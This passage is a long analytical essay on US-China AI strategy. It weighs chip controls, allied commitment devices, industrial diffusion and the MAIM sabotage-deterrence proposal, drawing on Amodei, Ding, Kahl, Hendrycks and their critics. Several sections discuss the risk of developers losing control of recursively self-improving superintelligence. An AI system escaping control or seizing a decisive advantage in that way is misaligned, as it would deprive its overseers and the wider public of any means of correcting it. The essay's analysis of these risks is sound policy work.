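These moves overlap in practice, and members would share chips with one another from the start. But much of what he promises them depends on AI systems that do not exist yet, while an ally whose firms make chip equipment would lose Chinese customers straight away.

### What the lead is for

Supporters want more from a lead than victory. Amodei describes it as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. Suppose the leader could finish in $t_L$ months at full speed and its rival in $t_R$ months. Chip controls delay the rival by $d$ months, and the leader wants to be at least $g$ months ahead at the finish. The time it can spend on extra care is then

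$$t_R + d - t_L - g.$$

If the leader is 24 months from transformative AI and its rival is 30 months away, controls that delay the rival by 24 months would extend the lead from 6 months to 30. A leader that wants a 12-month lead would then have 18 months to spare, whereas without the controls it would fall 6 months short.

A coalition can't plan on both an overwhelming lead and a long period of careful work, because any time it takes for extra care shortens its lead. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Even with the controls, the leader in this example would be six months short of a three-year lead, with no time for extra care. Amodei also doubts that the controls can delay China by more than a few years.

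The calculation also assumes that China is the nearest competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up may well be another American company a few months behind, in which case a lead over China would leave no room for caution unless the companies slowed down together. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework for them. By June he was calling for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three), and for the government to have the power to block their release. Without such rules, chip controls would mostly give American companies more time to race each other.

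Others hope to use a lead in negotiations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that extending the American lead over China would provide more time to manage risks and more leverage in international talks. A related list from the think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification methods. A lead can help in negotiations without being large enough for domination.

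Critics believe the strategy creates the danger it is meant to prevent. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely, and *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes the same complaint about Amodei's hostility to China. Max Tegmark, a physicist, calls the entente a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), because nobody knows how to control the superintelligence that the winner would build. Amodei replies that if the democracies halted, the autocracies would carry on, and that he sees no way to enforce a halt on everyone.

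Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from Chinese laboratories. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. These interests are a good reason to look for independent support for its claims about compute, several of which come from its own staff, but they don't make the claims false.

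### Why should allies trust the leader?

The leader needs its allies most at the beginning, when they control chokepoints such as lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. If the strategy succeeds, the leader will have AI that can help design replacements for these technologies, and the allies will have lost much of their bargaining power. C turned down A's offer in the earlier example for the same reason. The members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, have to consider this before they give up trade with China.

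Amodei promises that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the benefits will hold the coalition together. He doesn't explain what a member could do if the leader changed its mind. If self-improving AI can put a rival permanently behind, as he suggests, it can do the same to an ally. He also warns that the safeguards against abuse of power are already eroding in some democracies, so an ally cannot assume that future American governments will resemble the one that made the promise.

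In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the closely related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is achievable, but fear of one could lead an adversary to start a preventive war. Allies have the milder worry that the leader will cut off their access or dictate terms, but they have the same difficulty believing its assurances.

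Two features of powerful AI make promises hard to believe. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but become trivial to a country whose economy multiplies. And a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because overwhelming power changes the people already there.

Patell and Guest formalise this in a set of games. An aggressive government would gain $V_D$ from exploiting its advantage. If it has arranged in advance to lose $m$ whenever it does so, exploitation brings it $V_D - m$ and restraint brings it 0. The promise therefore holds only if

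$$m \ge V_D.$$

Costs that a government pays whether or not it later exploits its allies have no such effect. If it has already spent $m$ to show good faith, it ends up with $V_D - m$ from exploitation and $-m$ from restraint, so exploitation is better by $V_D$ however much it spent. An aggressive government would be willing to spend $m$, wait and break its word later. Expensive gestures towards allies are therefore little proof of good faith unless the leader would lose something by betraying them.

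The same condition shows what would make C believe A's promise of a fifth of the prize. After their victory, A can keep its word and have 80 percent, or fight C and win everything with a probability of 97.4 percent. Breaking the promise gains A an expected 17.4 percent of the prize, so A must stand to lose at least that much by breaking it. A smaller promise is easier to believe. If A promised 5 percent, which would be enough to make C prefer A to B, it would gain only 2.4 percent by breaking its word. So a leader may be able to hold a bloc together by guaranteeing its members modest benefits, if their alternatives are poor. But even 2.4 percent of a prize as large as Amodei expects could be more than any country can pledge today.

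### What outsiders could verify

Patell and Guest propose that model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave, should require models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Outsiders could read a published specification, and an ally could test whether the commercial version of the model refuses such requests, but this would reveal little about a military version. Outsiders would also have to be sure that no secret model exists. Developers cannot yet make models obey their specifications reliably, and anyone with access to the weights can easily undo the training. For now, a specification is a public promise that is somewhat inconvenient to break. It also would not stop a leader from overcharging allies or cutting them off, since neither clearly violates their sovereignty.

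Hardware limits would be harder to evade. Devices built into AI chips could prevent a system from acquiring especially threatening capabilities, such as carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could in principle count and examine them, but they would also need to track large amounts of compute across the United States to rule out hidden data centres. The technology may take several years to develop, which would be too late if powerful AI is only one or two years away, as Amodei thinks possible. A system with no obviously dangerous skills might also do general research that leads to new weapons, and no chip could easily separate that research from useful science.

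Institutional checks could begin much sooner. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. They would also stop the government withholding details of the most secret weapons programmes from most of the responsible members of Congress, at least for weapons derived from AI. Foreign governments can easily see whether Congress passes such a law, but they can't see whether a secret programme complies with it. Depending on its wording, a law could also miss attacks by autonomous systems. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as an operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an autonomous attack might meet neither condition. Even if Congress did pass a similar law, a later Congress could repeal it.

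Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative devices, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Outsiders would have to examine most of the American arsenal, make sure nobody was building unrestricted replacements, and trust that neither side could fool the sensors. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over certain territory, would be easier to check. Another device would automatically shut down important American assets, perhaps the power supply of military data centres, if the United States struck first, but an adversary might try to trigger it with a false alarm.

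Escrow is the device best suited to allies. The United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitments. Patell and Guest propose keeping a large number of AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control, while American users access them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Allied governments could verify this arrangement more easily than anything else on the list, because the chips would be on their territory and use their electricity.

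Escrow also conflicts with part of Amodei's plan. He worries about large data centres abroad because a host government could seize them, but an ally would be reassured because it could seize them. Washington might accept the risk in a close democratic ally, but only if it valued the ally's trust more than complete control. A very powerful leader might also take the chips back by force, though the host could destroy them first if it had enough warning. A fixed number of chips abroad would soon be a minor loss to a country that kept building data centres at home, so the deposit would have to grow too.

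## The case for securing industry, energy and wide adoption first

Amodei would secure chips first and expects AI to speed up manufacturing later. Supporters of the opposite order think rivals will copy the best model within months. After that, they argue, a country's wealth and military strength will depend on how many of its firms, factories and government offices can use AI, and on how much it can build. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, argued in a 2025 letter quoted by the Lowy Institute that Americans should build power plants, revive manufacturing and spread the use of AI, or China may do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

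### Diffusion theory

The historical argument comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2024 book by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, foundational advances such as electricity. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every sector of an economy can adopt such a technology, but that it makes a difference only once it has spread to its potential users.

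Ding argues that a general-purpose technology adds little to growth until ordinary firms have reorganised their work around it, which takes decades. That gives other countries plenty of time to learn about the invention, but they may still lack people who can use it. Firms need large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to a particular mill, hospital or warehouse. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers a country's skill infrastructure. He is arguing against what he calls leading-sector theory, in which a great power rises by inventing first in a few new industries and monopolising the profits.

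Using an older AI model widely could raise a country's productivity more than using the best model narrowly. As a rough illustration, suppose the best model raises productivity by 30 percent wherever firms use it, and an older model raises it by 20 percent. A country that uses the best model in a fifth of its economy gains 6 percent overall, while one that uses the older model in three-fifths gains 12 percent.

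Ding applies his theory to three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise, he gives more weight to the spread of machinery across many trades than to the cotton industry, which many accounts emphasise. In his account, machinery spread faster in Britain than in France because Britain had more skilled mechanics. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and to the many mechanical engineers that American colleges trained. The third case is Japan. Wellisz recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book, that in the 1980s Washington feared Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. Japan never overtook the United States, which Ding attributes to American firms' wider use of computers.

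Three cases are a small sample, and the last doesn't cleanly separate use from invention, because the United States also led in inventing computers and software. Still, they show that a country can dominate a celebrated new industry without becoming the leading economy.

Ding predicts that the AI contest will last decades and that the country that spreads the technology most widely will win. In his book, he judged the United States better placed at the time because its AI specialists were more likely to work throughout the economy. He had argued in a 2023 paper, which ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* discusses, that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. Americans who accept his theory therefore have some reason for optimism, although he made both judgements before China adopted its current plans for AI.

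### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, is more worried. In 2025 he and Jim Mitre argued that the United States is in five races with China and leads, narrowly, only in the race to build the best models. The table summarises their assessment from *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

| Race | Where the two countries stand | What Washington should do |
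|---|---|---|
| Building the best models | China is only months behind | Supply laboratories with compute, talent and energy; enforce chip controls; tighten security |
| Use by armed forces and intelligence agencies | American procurement is slow; China can turn civilian technology to military use more quickly | Develop applications jointly with AI companies |
| Use in the economy | The United States leads in software, China in manufacturing and robots | Subsidise AI and robots in industry; retrain displaced workers |
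| Supplying AI to other countries | American firms favour rich customers; China offers subsidised, "good enough" systems elsewhere | Finance projects in poorer countries |
| Cutting corners on safety | Both are tempted, and both could lose | Cooperate with China on incidents and safety practices |

Kahl and Mitre do not reject Amodei's chip controls, which they partly credit for the American lead, but they disagree with him about how much the best model is worth without the ability to use it. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Kahl called the most plausible outcome an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies would lead in advanced AI services and Chinese companies in AI for machines, factories and infrastructure.

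Kahl's best evidence is his claim in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that China installed 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. But China also has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. The total matters for how many drones or missiles a country could build, but the number per worker is a better measure of diffusion in Ding's sense. Kahl can therefore be right about China's industrial strength without refuting Ding's doubts about its ability to spread technology.

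Kahl also expects the two governments to view automation differently. China's population is ageing, and he thinks its leaders are fairly comfortable with robots taking over more of the work. In the United States, a wave of job losses could turn voters against AI and slow its adoption. This is one reason he and Mitre include retraining and better unemployment benefits in their plan for competing with China.

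### China's adoption plans

China has made wide adoption an official goal. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for AI in virtually every industry and part of society by 2035. According to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

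The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. The devices include phones and computers as well as robots and connected cars. China could come close to its target by selling many new phones, with little effect on its factories.

A separate plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, is more specific. The plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises and supporting open-source AI. The government also wants industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, and it wants specialised models for every industrial sector. A third plan, also translated by CSET, calls for a preliminary system for integrating AI with the energy industry by 2027.

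Open-source models suit this strategy because a factory can download and adapt one without waiting for Chinese laboratories to catch up with American ones. But the State Council also wants more compute, data and talent, so China is pursuing chips as well as adoption. These documents show what the government wants, which may differ from what firms will do.

### The industrial explosion

Ding's theory concerns a technology that people have to put to use. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider what would happen if AI could do the work itself, including physical work. They describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers and later runs robots and factories that build more robots and factories. They also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still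 win the race to industrial dominance.

At present the supply of workers limits this kind of growth, since a new factory is useless if nobody can staff it. Robots would remove the limit. For an economy with a single industry, the fastest possible growth rate is then

$$g = \frac{1-a-d}{k},$$

where $a$ is the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy, $d$ is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and $k$ is the capital, including robots and chips, needed to produce one unit of output a year. If $a+d = 0.5$ and $k = 0.6$, the growth rate is 0.83 a year and output doubles every ten months. If people consume half of the surplus, it doubles every twenty months.

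In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does a similar calculation with US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year if it reinvested all of it, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half. Allowing for construction delays, full reinvestment would still double output in well under two years. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small fraction of total output.

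These figures show how fast such an economy could grow, but not whether anyone will build it. Binder assumes AI that can do all human work at a competitive cost, and says current systems are not close to this. He also notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best.

Even with such AI, growth would be slow in the first years. Today's economy makes few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build more, so Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. Electricity grows slowly because the sector is already large and needs a lot of capital, which is a good reason to build power plants before the AI arrives.

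China may also be able to expand faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. If demand surged as it did in past wars, output of established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months.

### A worked example with two countries

Suppose country A has the better AI and country B has twice as much industry. A's industry produces 100 units a year and B's produces 200. A gets AI that can run factories two years before B does, and neither country's industry grows until it has such AI. If A then doubles its output every $d_A$ years and B every $d_B$ years, their outputs $t$ years after A's start are

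$$Q_A = 100 \times 2^{t/d_A}, \qquad Q_B = 200 \times 2^{(t-2)/d_B} \quad (t \ge 2).$$

A doubles every 12 months. The table compares it with B at two different speeds:

| Years after A's start | A | B, doubling every 12 months | B, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 51,200 |

If both countries double at the same speed, A's head start is worth two doublings and B's larger base only one, so A remains twice as large. If B instead doubles every nine months, it catches up in year five and is twice as large as A by year eight, because a lasting difference in speed eventually outweighs any fixed head start.

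The example favors A because A's output doubles from the first year. If all of A's industry instead grew as slowly as Binder expects electricity supply to grow, A would produce only 141 units when B got the same AI, compared with B's 200. If B followed the same path two years behind, A would not catch up until year six. B would produce more until then, and could use that time to copy A's technology or to arm.

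A larger base is a further advantage if growth accelerates as the economy gets bigger. In a simple model from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. An economy twice as large as its rival would then double in the time the rival took to grow by a third, leaving it three times as large.

Because countries trade, the relevant economic size is often that of a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it together if they traded with one another. The United States and its allies already have more than half. But Davidson thinks even a bloc with most of world output could outgrow the rest only by making a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, which would mean blocking many profitable sales by its own companies. The members would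 also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal participants could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this. Even if a bloc outgrew its rivals, it might not be able to dominate those with nuclear weapons.

### Can a lead in AI supply the missing industry?

People who put compute first reply that the best AI would let a country build or buy the industry it lacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that physical infrastructure would become the main bottleneck after AGI, but in an interview with Rodriguez he predicts a rapid economic transformation that would overcome it. A commenter on an online copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody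 attacked or blockaded it. The commenter reasons that spies and imitators work at human speed and could not keep up with a country whose AI was making discoveries much faster.

This reply also weakens Ding's argument. In his historical cases, countries needed many skilled people to adapt a new technology, and training them took decades. AI that could do an engineer's work would supply those skills itself. Binder expects the spread of such AI to resemble the arrival of skilled workers more than the spread of cars or trains, and thinks slow adoption would delay the industrial explosion by a few years at most.

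Industrial equipment may be harder to buy than to design. Binder expects machinery prices to rise at first as investors compete for a limited supply. A rival that makes the machines or refines the minerals could also refuse to sell. Instead of buying machinery, American companies could use their AI to direct workers in existing factories abroad. In Forethought's example, German workers build robots by following an American AI's instructions. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains, and the robots would be in Germany. A single American seller could charge much more and perhaps buy the factories later.

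The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much industry a country needs before AI can build the rest. The commenter accepts that the effect of a blockade would depend on this. If a few factories and ordinary materials are enough, a country should secure compute first. If AI needs thousands of specialised plants and a large surplus of electricity to start from, the advantage goes to the country that already has them, even if its AI is somewhat older.

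The best test would be to compare growth in physical output in the United States and China once AI can do most engineering and planning work, assuming the United States still has better models and China still has more factories. If the compute-first view is right, American construction times should fall toward or below Chinese ones, and American production of robots and electrical equipment should grow by a larger percentage each year than China's. If Chinese production grows faster with older models, the industry-first view is right. The test works only if Chinese factories cannot use the best American models, and slow building permits in the United States could hide the effect of better AI.

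The earliest evidence on this question may come from the construction of data centres and their power supplies, where American AI companies can use their best models and have the strongest motive to build faster. Robot installations from 2024 cannot settle the question because AI did not yet run most factories, nor can scores on AI tests, because a country can lead on all of them and still be slow to build.

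## The case for deterring rivals from building superintelligence alone

A country that has fallen behind in chips or factories can attack the leader's AI projects before they are finished. This possibility is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy proposed in the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that comes close to sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state should dare to try.

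### The argument step by step

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument in reply to critics. It has six premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not trust it to hold back, which is the commitment problem in an extreme form.
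3. The likeliest route to such a position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without human help. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. The developer could also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to worry.
4. Rivals will notice, because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it.
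5. Rivals can also act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.
6. Fixing these weaknesses soon would take so much time and effort that the project would become much less competitive.

The conclusion is that a state seeking sole control will probably lose its project before completion, and does better not to try.

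The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a project that it regards as a threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it, and that it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with reliable verification.

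In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asks how likely all this is. Delaney reduces the argument to three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Premise | Delaney's credence | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Influential Chinese are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence |
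| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | States will take great risks to preserve their sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

Each credence assumes that the premises above it are true, so Delaney can multiply them to get about 25 percent. The result is very sensitive to his guesses. A credence of 80 percent in each premise would give 51 percent, and 50 percent in each would give 12.5 percent.

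The first two premises may be weaker than he thinks. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to steal the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would damage the research that China hoped to copy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. And if nuclear weapons would protect China even from a rival with superintelligence, as James Fearon argues, China has less to fear from coming second.

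### What to invest in first

A government that relies on deterrence needs spies who can follow a rival's research, analysts who can tell when it becomes dangerous, and cyber forces with options ready. It also needs an escalation ladder, a planned series of responses that starts with limited disruption and becomes more severe if the rival continues. Delaney would add war plans for different kinds of AI crisis, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a project do not have to improvise. A government can do all of this without a frontier AI developer at home. Russia may therefore have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it cannot compete in AI otherwise.

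Deterrence also changes where and how a state should build its own data centres. According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for dominance should favour building them far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Developers should also not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can watch a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need for missiles. Someone who prefers the race should instead harden the data centres, learn to train models across many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

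This is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down American research. But weak security also lets in attackers other than the rival that the balance depends on. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the United States and China both have an interest in keeping the most capable models away from smaller states and criminals. He suggests a common minimum standard of security for perhaps the five to ten most capable projects, and thinks the two powers might prefer to be well protected against each other. For now, they have little choice but to remain vulnerable. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most sophisticated state attackers.

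### Could a rival tell when to act?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the threshold that triggers a response. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, it has the will to act, the threatened harm outweighs what the other side could gain, and the other side responds to incentives.

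Hendrycks's preferred red line is a large fleet of AIs that does AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this comes far too late, because the step from such research to a decisive weapon might be very short. A country could also approach the line gradually, with each new model taking over a little more of the research and no single step looking serious enough to justify an attack. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make automated research possible would also be difficult, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. A foreign government has to judge a model's capabilities from outside, when even the developers can't predict them exactly and often improve the model considerably after training.

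Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem because, as Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event to respond to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would be enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Governments can clarify their limits through talks, and if talks fail, they can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

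The power grid is an easy case, though, because an attack that shuts it down is plainly hostile, whatever the exact threshold. Training a better programming model, by contrast, is normal business for several companies, and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have brought the early stages of self-improving AI. A rival that tolerates each step has no obvious point at which to start objecting.

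MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to open their projects to inspection, which would make a threshold easier to monitor. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a believable threat to get the inspections. A state could instead threaten a rival's other assets until the rival agreed to inspections, but he knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist the blackmail. Espionage could also solve the problem if it is good enough to support the first threats. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they describe deterrence as beginning with each state's own spies and maturing into shared verification.

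Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are far easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does research. But states would then be preventing advanced AI in general, including the beneficial uses that MAIM is meant to permit.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Deterrence by denial works by convincing a state that its project will fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do this. If a training run is damaged, the developer can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies more than those centrifuges did and has many different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with physical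 strikes.

Delaney answers that computing power is now very centralised and that dispersing or hardening it would give the rival time to catch up. A saboteur could also make the owner distrust its model, perhaps just by claiming to have tampered with it. An army would hesitate to give a distrusted model control of weapons.

Some of the evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies in an imagined race. Abecassis reports that in two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

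These games are weak evidence about what sabotage can achieve. Abecassis calls them a limited sample and doesn't say how many there were. In any such exercise, the rules or the organisers determine how much damage an attack does, so the outcome partly reflects their assumptions. They are somewhat better evidence about behaviour, because the players raced despite knowing that their rivals might sabotage them, although people in a game don't risk a real war.

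A delay could still be enough, because MAIM is meant to prevent *sole* control. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, the rival catches up. But if the two sides sabotage each other equally, the race slows and the lead stays the same. A delay also has to come early, because the same six months matter more once AI is recursively improving itself.

A simple calculation shows how much denial has to accomplish. Let $V$ be the value of sole control to a state, $c$ the cost of the project and $q$ the chance that sabotage stops it. If giving up is worth 0, the state is deterred only when

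$$(1-q)V - c < 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > 1 - \frac{c}{V}.$$

If the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to make leaders give up. Leaders who dislike risk might give up at a lower success rate. Leaders who expect a rival to continue in their place would give up only at a higher rate, since giving up would then have a negative value.

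Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its project whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well try. In the formula, the only additional loss from trying is the money, $c$.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some state might race regardless, but argue that the threat would still be useful. If rivals reserve their severest responses for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the racing state has a reason to use safer ones. It also has to divert resources from research to protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would reveal its intentions and make stronger measures easier to justify. These are real benefits, but they only slow and steer a race, while the strategy was originally supposed to deter states from starting one.

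### Would sabotage lead to war?

If denial is too weak, the threatening state can add deterrence by punishment, meaning harm that goes beyond the project. Suppose that trying also brings a loss of $P$ from attacks on other assets. The state is deterred when

$$P > (1-q)V - c.$$

If the prize is worth a hundred times the project's cost and sabotage works half the time, the punishment needed to deter the state has to do harm worth 49 times the project's cost. Abecassis therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats of much wider attacks, which are more dangerous than denial because they invite retaliation.

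Delaney ranks the possible measures by severity, from cyberattacks, which are already common between rivals, through covert sabotage and assassinations to missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the most severe ones. Escalating gradually would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate. But computing power is so closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see an attack on a data centre as the beginning of a larger war.

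Rehman and colleagues also warned that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early, and they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They attribute most of the danger to the race itself. They think leaving projects visible and vulnerable is safer, because a state that could neither see nor disrupt a rival's project might consider a preventive war.

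Their reply is persuasive if states already believe that superintelligence is near and decisive. If states are unsure, an announced policy of sabotage could itself create a crisis, because a government that has promised to act at a vague threshold may feel that it has to act on a doubtful report or lose its credibility.

Whether a policy of deterrence is worth this risk is a separate question from whether states will adopt one. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't interrupt. For illustration, say that developers would learn to control superintelligence 80 percent of the time with a slowdown and 50 percent without one. Let a future that America dominates be worth 1, a future shared with China 0.8, and a nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence 0. If $w$ is the chance that deterrence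 ends in nuclear war, it is better than the race when

$$(1-w)\times 0.8\times 0.8 > 0.5\times 1,$$

which means that $w$ has to be below about 22 percent. Someone who values the shared future at only 0.6 would prefer the race even if deterrence carried no risk of war, because 0.8 × 0.6 is less than 0.5. People can thus agree about every military fact and still disagree about MAIM, depending on how much they dislike sharing the future and how much they expect extra time to help.

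### Protecting one's own project

A leader that expects sabotage could try to avert it in three ways, according to Mueller in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

The first is denial, used here by the project's owner against the attacker. The owner can hide or harden its facilities, defend them actively, and keep spare capacity at home or in allied countries. These measures don't depend on the attacker believing a promise about future behaviour. But the owner pays for most of them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly against inexpensive attacks. Poor odds will usually discourage an invasion because it is so expensive, but computer sabotage may cost so little that it is worth attempting with hardly any chance of success. Mueller notes that denial can extend to attacking the rival's means of attack first, with an obvious risk of war.

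The second approach is punishment, in which the owner threatens to retaliate. The United States can rely on armed forces it already has, and its nuclear weapons probably discourage any attack large enough to cripple its AI industry. Nuclear weapons are much less useful against small or deniable attacks, because the threat is hard to believe and the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening the attacker's AI in return is not enough either. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess, because a state that is losing the race would gladly lose its own AI to take out the leader's more valuable one.

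The third approach is reassurance. States sometimes attack because they cannot bear what will happen if they don't, as Japan did in 1941. The leader can make waiting more tolerable by exchanging technology, allowing outsiders to observe its work, or leaving its own data centres open to attack, as the supporters of MAIM propose. Mueller thinks such vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the infrastructure and much of it is redundant. Rivals also change their opinion of a country slowly and trust its actions more than its words. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

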